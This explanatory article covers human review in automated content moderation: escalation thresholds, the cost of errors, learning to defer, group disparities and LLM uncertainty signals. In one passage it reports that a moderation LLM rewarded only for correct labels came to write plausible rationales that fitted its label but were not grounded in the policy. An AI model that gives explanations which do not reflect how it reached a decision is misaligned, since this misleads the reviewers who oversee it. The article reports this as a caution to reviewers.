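# Human Review in Automated Content Moderation: Escalation Thresholds, Automation Bias and the Delegation of Decisions to Algorithms

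## How does automated moderation work, and where can a person stand in it?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and the law, and acting on violations. The service may remove the post, restrict the account, or demote the post, which leaves it up but shows it to fewer people. On the forums of the 2000s, human moderators read everything. Large platforms have since automated most of that reading. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts from Facebook and Instagram every day, most of them automatically and often before anyone has seen them.

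People still write the rules for automated moderation, choose the confidence level at which the software acts, judge the cases it refers to them, and hear complaints from users. "Human review" can mean any of these jobs.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photo of herself and her friends, with a caption in which she jokingly calls herself an old racial slur.

The first check compares the upload with material that the platform has already judged. In hash-matching, software reduces a file to a short string of characters, called a hash, and looks it up in a list of hashes of banned files. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, point out that small alterations easily defeat exact matching. Platforms therefore try to catch near-copies too, but this is hard to do accurately, as three images in Meta's *How enforcement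 technology works* (2022) show. The first carries a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost the same, but two changed words make the headline accurate. If the match is loose enough to catch the screenshot, it also removes the accurate version, and tightening it lets the screenshot through.

The user's photo matches nothing, so it goes on to a model that returns a confidence score, here a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the post is to break a particular rule. Suppose the hate-speech model gives it 0.7. The score has no effect by itself. At Meta, a separate system uses predictions to decide whether to delete the post, demote it, or escalate it (send it to a human reviewer). *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, which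 has two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes much the same division, in which the system removes a post when it is "near-certain" and queues it for review when it is less certain. If the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.95, the post with the slur goes to a reviewer.

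Meta ranks cases by severity, how quickly people are sharing the content and how likely it is to break a rule. A joke among friends ranks low on the first two, so the post does not go to the front of the queue. When its turn comes, software routes it to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge. That reviewer may get extra background, such as the fact that some people use a historical slur as self-empowerment, and Meta's *How review teams work* adds that reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists. In this case the reviewer leaves the post up, and the verdict becomes training data for the model. Posts that never reach a reviewer yield no verdicts, so the model's own scores help determine which examples it learns from.

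If the caption had scored 0.97, the system would have removed it without human review. The user would have received a notice and could have appealed, and only then might a person have read her caption. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, observes that Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, likewise involves "appropriately qualified staff" only after the first decision, which may be fully automated.

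### Learning from examples, or reading the rules

The model that produced the 0.7 could be one of two types. The first is a conventional classifier, which learns from examples. People follow written guidelines to label thousands of posts as violating or not, and training adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs agree with the labels. The classifier never receives the guidelines, so it can only learn what the posts labelled unsafe have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains.

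Such a model is quick and cheap to run but slow to change. When the policy changes, people have to label posts and retrain the model, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data is often impractical. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that policy staff at Meta label a few hundred examples to set the standard, and that expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week.

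A large language model (LLM), trained on large amounts of text to follow written instructions, takes the platform's policy as input. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the prompt contains an instruction, the policy, the post and details of the account. The model returns a chain of reasoning, a label and a probability that the post breaks the policy. The platform applies a threshold to that probability, as it would to a classifier's score. Staff change the rule by editing the policy text in the prompt.

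The evidence is mixed on whether this solves the labelling problem. Small changes of wording or layout, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can shift an LLM's verdicts. Palla and colleagues argue that thousands of labels average out one annotator's misreading of the policy, whereas a single prompt offers no such averaging. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) argues more broadly that a written policy in a prompt never fully determines how the model applies it.

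OpenAI's tests partly support this. In October 2025 the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, an LLM built for this job that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version classified 46.3% of test items correctly under every policy supplied at once, against 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. The test is strict because an item counts only if the model is right on every policy. With ten independent policies, a model that got each one right 93% of the time would pass on only about 48% of items. Stronger models have appeared since. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat the LLM, and that the LLM is too slow and needs too much computing power to run on everything. Internally, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out the content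 worth a closer look and runs the LLM only on that.

An LLM's probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, because its reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time it writes the label. A threshold therefore does little to separate uncertain cases from clear ones. To address this, Liu and colleagues sample several chains of reasoning for the same post and average the results. The reasons an LLM gives for its labels can also mislead reviewers. When the Meta team rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and in further runs it wrote plausible rationales that fitted the label but were no better grounded in the policy. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a sensible-looking reason beside a flag is what produced it.

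### Counting the errors

Any scoring model can make two kinds of error. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against a post or account that broke no rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is rule-breaking content that stays up. If 5,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, and the model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it misses 500 violations and flags 9,950 posts that broke no rule.

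| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the model catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of flags (or of removals, if the system acts on every flag) that are correct, here 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31%. Although the model wrongly flags only one innocent post in a hundred, more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong because innocent posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1. Accuracy hides this problem because it counts all posts, and the model classifies 98.96% of them correctly. A model that flagged nothing would score 99.5%.

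Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the number of innocent posts flagged to 995 and raises precision to 82%. In practice, a platform usually lowers the false-flag rate by raising the threshold, which also reduces recall.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 break the rule. A model can rank posts correctly, from most to least likely to break the rule, and still be badly calibrated. People who set a threshold of 0.9 would then be wrong to assume that a post at that score has a 90% chance of breaking the rule.

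Precision and recall make it easier to interpret the figures that platforms and their critics publish. Meta states that, for most kinds of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it. This differs from recall because it excludes violations that nobody found. The digital-rights group EFF cites leaked Meta documents according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, which would be very bad. Read literally, it would mean that the system deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which is hard to believe.

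### The places a person can occupy

If a reviewer in this example decides every flagged case before the system acts, 14,450 posts go to review, and the 9,950 innocent ones may stay up. The 500 missed violations also stay up, because no reviewer sees them. The reviewer may or may not see the model's prediction. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey that uses moderation as its running example, distinguishes oversight from abstention. In oversight, a person accepts or rejects the model's prediction. In abstention, the system assigns each case either to the model or to a person, who decides independently. The survey adds a third, more experimental arrangement in which the model and the person correct each other's reasoning over several rounds.

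The system can instead remove content immediately and have a person review the removals later. This limits the spread of real violations, but content removed by mistake stays down for hours or days. Appeals are a form of this later review in which users choose what the reviewer sees. Users add context that the model lacked, but appeals against removals can reveal only wrongful removals, and only those that someone contests.

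Auditors work on samples. If they draw at random from all posts, including those the model left alone, they can find violations that were never flagged or reported. This is laborious, because at the rates above an auditor would read nearly 2,000 unflagged posts for each violation found, but it is about the only way to estimate how many violations go undetected. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) argues for measuring prevalence, the concentration of violating material, because it includes content that nobody detected or reported.

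The people who write the policy and set the thresholds are furthest from the individual post. Mark Zuckerberg did this in January 2025 when he announced that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), people keep this job and make the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts, as AI takes on more of the rest.

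The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. That seems right for a decision about one person's welfare benefits. In moderation, though, a person can prevent more mistakes by changing the system than by reviewing individual posts. In the example, a change that halves the false-flag rate spares 4,975 innocent posts, far more than one reviewer could rescue in a day.

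Writers on automation often sort these arrangements by where a person stands in relation to a "loop". With a person *in* the loop, nothing takes effect until that person decides. With a person *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop or reverse it. With people *out* of the loop, nobody takes part in the individual case. Writers use these terms loosely, and one platform can fit all three descriptions if it handles posts differently depending on their scores.

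Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a finer scale, with ten levels, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table pairs these levels with illustrations from moderation.

| Level | What the computer does | In moderation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A forum moderator reads every post |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then one | The review screen suggests "hate speech: remove" (level 4) |
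| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A reviewer clicks "confirm" and the post goes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The post goes after an hour unless a reviewer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Each automatic removal appears on a reviewer's list |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person on request (8) or when its program calls for it (9) | A person learns of a removal through an audit or an alert |
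| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the person | No one at the platform ever looks at the case |

The model also separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This may be the more useful half of the model for moderation. A platform can truthfully state that a person makes every removal decision (level 4 or 5 for that function) while software alone determines which posts that person sees. Leaving up the 985,550 unflagged posts in the example is also a decision, automated at level 10 unless a user reports a post or an auditor happens to sample it.

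### Why neither extreme is simple

The first obstacle to having people review everything is the number of posts. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts per reviewer per month, or about seven per second over a 160-hour working month. Even if reviewers saw only flagged posts, at the flag rate in the example, each reviewer would have ten seconds per case.

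Delay is another obstacle. In Lykouris and Weng's model, people view a post only for a limited time after it goes up, so a correct verdict after that period prevents no harm.

Full automation is difficult because the meaning of a message can depend on context the system doesn't have. A message may be ironic or refer to an event outside the platform, and whether a remark is bullying often depends on how two people know each other. Human reviewers also lack some of this information, which is one argument for letting users explain themselves on appeal.

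Automated moderation is harder in some languages than in others. EFF cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired few annotators who speak these languages. LLMs depend less on such labels, but their performance also varies by language. On a translated test of general knowledge, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI cautions that the test does not directly measure how well the model classifies content under a policy.

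Automation may also ease the psychological strain on moderators, who look at extremely disturbing material for a living, often for low pay. EFF, which is otherwise wary of automated moderation, counts this relief among its possible benefits, and Neumann and Turk list pressure on mental health among the reasons companies are trying LLMs. How much relief reviewers get depends on which posts the software handles for them. Models are best at clear and repetitive cases, including new copies of horrifying images that reviewers have already judged, so nobody needs to look at those again. But Meta also credits its technology with letting review teams concentrate on severe, viral, novel and complex content, instead of the reports of harmless posts that once took up much of their time. Under that system, a reviewer may well see fewer violent images in total, but also fewer harmless posts in between.

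## When should the model act alone?

The joking caption scored 0.7 and went to a reviewer because its platform had set thresholds of 0.3 and 0.95. They determine which posts a person sees, so a platform should be able to explain how it chose them. The usual method compares expected losses and goes back to C. K. Chow, who asked in papers of 1957 and 1970 when a character-recognition machine should decline to guess. Under his rule, the machine declines when its best guess has a higher expected loss than declining. Computer scientists call this choice the reject option.

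*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses Chow's rule as two thresholds for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining to answer. The model outputs "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, outputs "no" if it is below *c*, and declines in between. If *c* = 0.2, the model declines when the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8.

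When a moderation model declines to decide, the post goes to a reviewer, who costs money and sometimes makes mistakes. This changes the thresholds for acting alone, as does any difference in harm between the two kinds of error, which may be large.

### The cost of each option

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a post breaks the rule. A wrongful removal causes a loss of *a*, a missed violation a loss of *b* and a review a loss of *r*. The reviewer decides wrongly with probability *e*, which for simplicity is the same for violations and innocent posts.

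| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Remove | (1 − *p*)*a* |
| Leave up | *pb* |
| Review | *r* + *e*[(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*] |

If *p* is the probability that a post broke a rule, removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability *p*. Sending it to review incurs a fixed loss *r* plus the expected loss from reviewer error. The platform picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Only the ratios between the losses matter, so they can be measured in any common unit.

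With *a* = *b* = 5, *r* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.05, the expected loss for the caption with *p* = 0.7 is 0.3 × 5 = 1.50 for removal, 0.7 × 5 = 3.50 for leaving it up, and 0.25 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.50 for review, so review is clearly the best option. Because the two errors are equally bad here, the expected loss from review is 0.50 at every value of *p*. Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than review when *p* is below 0.10, and removing it does when *p* is above 0.90.

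In general, the two thresholds are:

- leave the post up below (*r* + *ea*) / [(1 − *e*)*b* + *ea*]
- remove it above [(1 − *e*)*a* − *r*] / [(1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*]

| | *a* | *b* | *e* | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Weaker reviewers | 5 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Costlier wrongful removals | 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

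The more errors reviewers make, the narrower the band of posts worth reviewing. When the two errors are weighted equally, the lower threshold is *e* + *r*/*a*, so each extra percentage point of reviewer error moves both thresholds one point towards the middle. At an error rate of 45% the band disappears, so the model might as well decide every post alone.

This creates an awkward incentive because the platform partly controls *e*. If it trains its reviewers badly and gives them ten seconds per case, *e* will rise and the formula, though arithmetically correct, will favor more automation. In the second row of the table, a reviewed case costs 1.00 in total, but the review itself costs only 0.25. The platform could spend three times as much on each review to bring the error rate down to 5% and still break even. Reviewers who copy the model's suggestion also raise *e*, specifically on the cases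 the model gets wrong.

Increasing the weight of a wrongful removal from 5 to 20 raises both thresholds. The upper threshold rises as expected, so the model may now remove a post by itself only if the chance of a mistake is below about 1 in 38, instead of 1 in 10. By demanding higher confidence at Meta, Zuckerberg in effect gave more weight to *a*, or less to *b*.

The rise in the lower threshold is less obvious. The platform used to send a post with *p* = 0.15 to review, but now leaves it up because a reviewer might wrongly remove it and that mistake has become more serious. If reviewers were perfect, the lower threshold would be *r*/*b* and wouldn't depend on *a*.

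A platform also can't get this band, from 0.22 to 0.97, by escalating whatever the model is most unsure about. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a legal analysis of such schemes, measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides. Any cut-off on entropy therefore produces a band centred on 0.5, which is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

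### Scams, satire and account bans

The pair of thresholds should vary by rule because mistakes do more harm under some rules than others. The table below illustrates this with invented harm values, again with *r* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.05.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Leave up below | Remove or ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam, reviewed at once | 5 | 20 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Scam, half the harm done before review | 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
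| Satire | 20 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Permanent account ban | 100 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

Someone who loses their savings to the scam will probably not get them back, so *b* is high. A genuine seller whose advert is removed by mistake can usually post it again, so *a* is low. That alone lowers the upper threshold from 0.90 to 0.78.

How fast a post spreads then makes a bigger difference than severity did. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a harmful post does damage in every period it stays up, and they suggest interpreting the damage per period as the number of views times the harm per view. A post that spreads fast may do much of its damage while it waits for a reviewer. If a share *w* of the harm happens before the verdict, the expected loss from review is *r* + *e*(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*[*w* + *e*(1 − *w*)]. When *w* is one half, the upper threshold for scams falls to 0.30.

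At that score, 70% of the posts that the model removes are innocent. Few platforms would want to defend this, even if the calculation supports it. The system could instead take a milder automatic action, such as stopping people from sharing or opening the post until a reviewer has looked at it. This would delay an honest seller by a few hours and keep a scam from most of its audience. The system can act at a lower score when the action does less harm to innocent users.

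Satire has the opposite problem, because deleting a joke about a politician that breaks no rule suppresses political speech, while leaving it up does little harm. Restoring the joke a week later may not help much, because the news it refers to has passed. Models are also bad at irony. Rules of this kind therefore need a wide review band. Consistent with this, X automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, according to its 2024 transparency report, cited in *HateBuffer* (2025). That may reflect a high value for *a*, or X may just not trust its model.

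A successful appeal can reduce the harm of a wrongful removal. Suppose half of the users whose posts are wrongly removed win an appeal, and restoring the post undoes 80% of the harm. The expected harm then falls by 40%, from 20 to 12. This lowers the upper threshold from 0.974 to 0.957 and raises the tolerated chance of a mistake at the threshold from 2.6% to 4.3%. A platform that sets its thresholds this way has to count the appeals that users actually win. If the notice is obscure or the decision takes a month, most of the reduction disappears.

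A permanent ban can take away someone's years of posts, their contacts and perhaps their income. It also prevents more harm than a single removal, because an account that stays can offend again. Even with *b* at 20, the upper threshold is 0.987. It is hard to check whether a model is right 98.7% of the time rather than 97%, since a sample of 200 such bans would contain about two or three mistakes at the first rate and six at the second. This seems a good reason to have a person confirm permanent bans, whatever the score.

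Posts under the same rule can also differ in how much harm or good they do. Lykouris and Weng point out that posts in the middle of the range aren't always the best use of a reviewer's time. For example, one type of post might be equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good. Deciding without a review loses half a unit on average. Another type might do ten units of harm in 30% of cases and ten units of good in the rest. This type looks less borderline, and the best guess is to leave it up, but doing so without a review loses three units on average, so a review is worth six times as much.

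### Unsure compared with whom?

So far *e* has been the same for all reviewers and posts. But a reviewer may be very good at spotting drug slang and bad at judging posts about regional politics. *Learning to defer* methods account for such differences by basing the decision to escalate on whether a person would do better than the model on that post. Under Chow's rule with a fixed cost, the decision depends only on how unsure the model is.

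Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the idea with a medical example. A model knows that it is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would have been better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore train the system on the mistakes of the whole pipeline. For each case, let *s* be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The combined loss is the sum over all cases of

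(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (person's loss + *γ*)

where *γ* is a fixed charge for using the person. If the person's loss is the same in every case, the second part is a constant and the problem turns back into the older one. Madras and colleagues prove this, so a rule with a fixed cost of declining is the special case in which the reviewer is equally good at everything.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when the loss is the number of errors, the best policy is to defer whenever the model is no more likely than the person to be right. In the notation above, with *a* = *b*, the system should escalate a post only if the model's chance of error exceeds *e* + *r*/*a*, where *e* is now the reviewer's chance of error on that post.

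Two examples show how much this matters if *r*/*a* is 0.05. In the first, a post in a regional dialect scores 0.6, and the only available reviewer reads the dialect badly and would be right 55% of the time. The fixed band from 0.10 to 0.90 sends the post to review, but the reviewer would be wrong slightly more often than the model and would also cost money. In the second, a message between two users scores 0.92 for bullying, so the fixed band lets the model remove it. But a reviewer who can read the whole conversation would be wrong only 1% of the time. The model's 8% chance of error is more than that 1% plus the 5% from *r*/*a*, so the message should go to a person even though the model is fairly sure.

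The sensible response to the first case is to find someone who reads the dialect. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces later research that extends the method to several experts with different strengths. The system then decides both whether to use a reviewer and which one.

Experiments by Madras and colleagues support the basic idea, although the decision-makers were simulated. They used two real datasets, on reoffending and patients' health. In one test, they made the simulated person unreliable for a subgroup (younger defendants or male patients) by flipping 30% of the answers. The system learned to defer less often on that subgroup and more often on the others. The simulated person was less accurate overall than the model, yet the best combinations of the two did better than either alone. A pair of thresholds on the model's score couldn't have achieved this, because the score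 contains no information about which cases the person is bad at.

Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together. If reviewers are excellent at one kind of post, a small model can then use its limited capacity on the rest. On an image task with only 2,000 training examples, the combined system was 70.1% accurate with joint training, against 62.3% with a method that trains the model first and then separately estimates when the expert will be right. The gain was much smaller on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. In one of the tests, joint training scored 92.9% and the separate method 92.4%, while a system given the expert's true error rates reached only 93.2%. A platform with plenty of data and a capable model may not lose much accuracy by using the simpler, separate method.

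It is harder to find out how often reviewers are wrong. That requires a correct answer from a source other than the reviewer, but moderation systems often treat the reviewer's verdict as correct. Lykouris and Weng's model also does this, because it assumes that reviewers see a post's true harm. A platform that makes the same assumption sets the reviewer error rate, *e*, to zero without measuring it.

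A platform could have a stronger panel decide a sample of cases again to learn where its reviewers make mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag tried something similar with human labels for small photographs. An average person named 97.8% of the horses correctly but only 91.0% of the cats. They trained a model to predict human errors using 5,000 images that had both a correct answer and human labels, then used it to estimate the errors people would make on another 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the separate method. Judging whether a post is hateful is harder than recognising a cat, so reviewers' error rates probably vary more from post to post.

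These methods mostly learn from a fixed set of labelled cases, but a working platform receives reviewers' verdicts late, and only for the posts it escalated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping the LLM fixed and updating the deferral policy as verdicts arrive.

### Costs and scores that nobody can vouch for

The cost rule gives precise thresholds, but its inputs are imprecise, especially the costs. It is hard to put a value on not deleting someone's joke, for example. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a moderation study mostly by staff of the company Zefr, is a rare published attempt to use real prices. It values a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and a mistake at the business the company expects to lose when customers leave because of uncaught errors. On these figures, a review costs about 0.64 times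 as much as a mistake.

That ratio is surprisingly high. With equal costs for both errors, the formulas above leave no review band, because deciding immediately on even a complete toss-up results in half a mistake on average, which is cheaper than a review. Zefr's system still escalates posts, for two reasons. It can only accept the LLM's label or pay a reviewer, so it can't save money by reversing a doubtful label. Its cost formula also counts a missed error as a cost and a caught error as a saving, which doubles the weight of each error. Bachar and colleagues report that changing the ratio doesn't alter which method of estimating uncertainty performs best, but it does change which posts a person sees.

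Lost customers are also an odd measure of harm. The measure excludes harm to a person defamed by a post unless a customer leaves over it. A platform might reasonably want to know its commercial losses, but it shouldn't confuse them with the harm a mistake does to the people affected.

When a platform chooses thresholds, it implicitly judges how bad each kind of mistake is, even if it refuses to do so explicitly. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.95 are the best choice only if a wrongful removal is about four times as bad as a missed violation and the burden of a review is about a seventh of the harm of a missed violation. Calculating these ratios from the thresholds gives people specific judgments to dispute. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, for example, can see that the thresholds are wrong by their standards.

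People don't have to agree exactly on the values, either. Suppose one adviser puts *a* at 10 and another at 40, with *b* = 5 and the other values as before. The first wants thresholds of 0.14 and 0.95, the second 0.33 and 0.99. Both would still send every post between 0.33 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and they would disagree only about posts between 0.14 and 0.33 or between 0.95 and 0.99.

The score is the second doubtful input. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Suppose that posts with a score of 0.92 break the rule only 80% of the time. At the starting costs, the platform expects each automatic removal at that score to cost 0.40, less than the 0.50 for a review, but the true cost is 1.00. The system therefore skips reviews that would have halved the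 loss on these posts, and its own figures don't show this. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly off and proposed using several thresholds, tied to the classes, instead of one.

The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A platform can therefore concentrate its checks near the thresholds. For example, it can have people label a random sample of posts that score just above the upper threshold, and raise that threshold if too many are innocent. This works less well for an LLM whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, because the platform first needs a better estimate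 of the model's uncertainty.

### When escalation widens the gap between groups

A threshold that works well on average can still serve some users badly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that answer only when they are confident. As the models declined more often, average accuracy on the answered cases rose on all five datasets, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy often gained much less.

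Letting a model answer only when it is confident can widen the accuracy gap between groups. In one dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the cases where it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to name the hair colour, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell. The dataset closest to moderation contains 448,000 online comments, which the model had to classify as toxic or not. Jones and colleagues grouped them by the correct label and by whether they mentioned Christianity. As the model declined more comments, accuracy for the worst-performing group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

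Raising the confidence a model needs to act alone can lower its accuracy on some groups of comments, because a model can be confidently wrong. If certain words often appear in toxic comments in the training data, the model may give high toxicity scores to harmless comments that use them, and those comments are never sent for review. Sending the doubtful cases to reviewers then removes many of the model's correct answers for this group and leaves the confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, a higher threshold lowers accuracy on any group for which the model is right less than half the time.

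Their figures cover only the cases that the model keeps. In moderation, a person decides the others, but even a good reviewer may not make up the difference. In an experiment with tweets, Mozannar and Sontag used software to guess which were in African-American English, then compared how often innocent tweets in each group were labeled hate speech or offensive. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226, meaning the rate was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English. They then added a simulated expert that was equally and highly accurate for both groups, with a gap of just 0.03. When they deferred cases to the expert by comparing its confidence with the model's, the gap for the whole system rose to 0.449.

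So adding an almost even-handed reviewer doubled the system's unfairness. This can happen if the system sends the reviewer mostly innocent tweets from one group but leaves the other group's innocent tweets to the model, which misclassifies them with high confidence. With a different simulated expert, who was *less* accurate on tweets outside African-American English, the gap shrank to 0.151. A platform would therefore learn little about the fairness of the combined decisions by auditing the model and the reviewers separately. Because the experts were simulated, the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

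Newer work finds more causes of unequal treatment. Sargeant and colleagues stress that scores can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated within a group. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.92, and 920 of them break the rule. Nine hundred of the 1,000 posts are in the majority dialect, and 94% of those are violations. The other 100 are in a minority dialect, and only 74% of those are violations. With an upper threshold of 0.90, the system removes all 1,000 posts. It wrongly removes 6% of the majority's posts and 26% of the minority's, even though the score matches the overall violation rate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examines how moderation services sold to other companies remove too much or too little when hate speech targets particular groups or the language varies.

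Correcting the scores for each dialect would send the minority's posts to review. Sargeant and colleagues argue that referring uncertain cases to a person could itself amount to unlawful discrimination in the UK. In their hypothetical cases on consumer credit and reoffending, the people about whom the model is uncertain wait longer and depend on whichever official gets their file. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also objects that declining to decide when confidence is low burdens small groups most, and proposes that a model should decline only when the evidence rules out both possible answers.

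The objection has less force in moderation than in lending, provided that the post stays up during review. A loan applicant has no loan while waiting, but a user may not even notice that a post is under review. If the platform hides posts until someone has reviewed them, the two cases are much more alike. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions may use uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people they would rather not serve. A platform could do the same by holding back posts from a group it finds troublesome and letting the queue grow.

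Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the model to do as well as possible on its worst group. This made its accuracy more equal across groups before it declined any cases, and declining then helped every group. The method requires group labels for the training data. Madras and colleagues mention another option, setting a separate threshold for each group, which requires group information when the system makes its decision. A platform has this information for languages or can get it easily. It would have to guess dialect or religion, much as Mozannar and Sontag did with their tweets, and storing guesses about users' ethnicity or faith creates a new risk for the people the platform wants to protect.

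## How can a system tell that it may be wrong?

The cost rule needs a probability for each post. To get one from an LLM, a platform has to find signs of uncertainty in the model's text or in the numbers the model computes to produce it. Several such signs are available, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### Signs of doubt in the output

An LLM writes in small units called tokens, and it computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. If the prompt asks for a verdict of a single token, these probabilities show how strongly the model prefers its answer. Bachar and colleagues allow four answers: yes, no, not enough evidence, and definition unclear. Suppose two posts produce these invented probabilities:

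| | Yes | No | Not enough evidence | Definition unclear | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| Post B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.79 |

The top probability is 0.50 for both posts. Post A looks more doubtful by margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, while post B looks more doubtful by entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the answers. With only two possible answers, the three measures always rank posts in the same order. Even with four possible answers, they performed almost identically in Bachar and colleagues' tests.

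All three depend on the prompt as well as the post. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrongly flagged 97% of a set of harmless prompts written to look dangerous. When Hu swapped the two letters, it flagged 33%, which suggests that much of its apparent certainty about the content was a preference for the letter A.

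Developers can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, for example from 1 to 10. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, as OpenAI's interface did for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model that Hu tested. But the model generates this rating as text, like the rest of its answer. The ratings are also coarse, so many posts receive the same score and a threshold can't separate them.

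Another method is to run the same prompt several times, with some randomness, and count how often the verdicts agree. This measures how stable the answer is, but a model that consistently misreads a slang term will give the same wrong answer every time. Running the prompt five times also takes about five times the computation. In Hu's tests, agreement across five samples was usually the worst of the three signals at picking out errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the reverse for a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's ordinary confidence signal had saturated, so it was similar for right and wrong answers, and only consistency across samples helped. Repeated sampling may therefore be most useful where signals that need less computation have failed.

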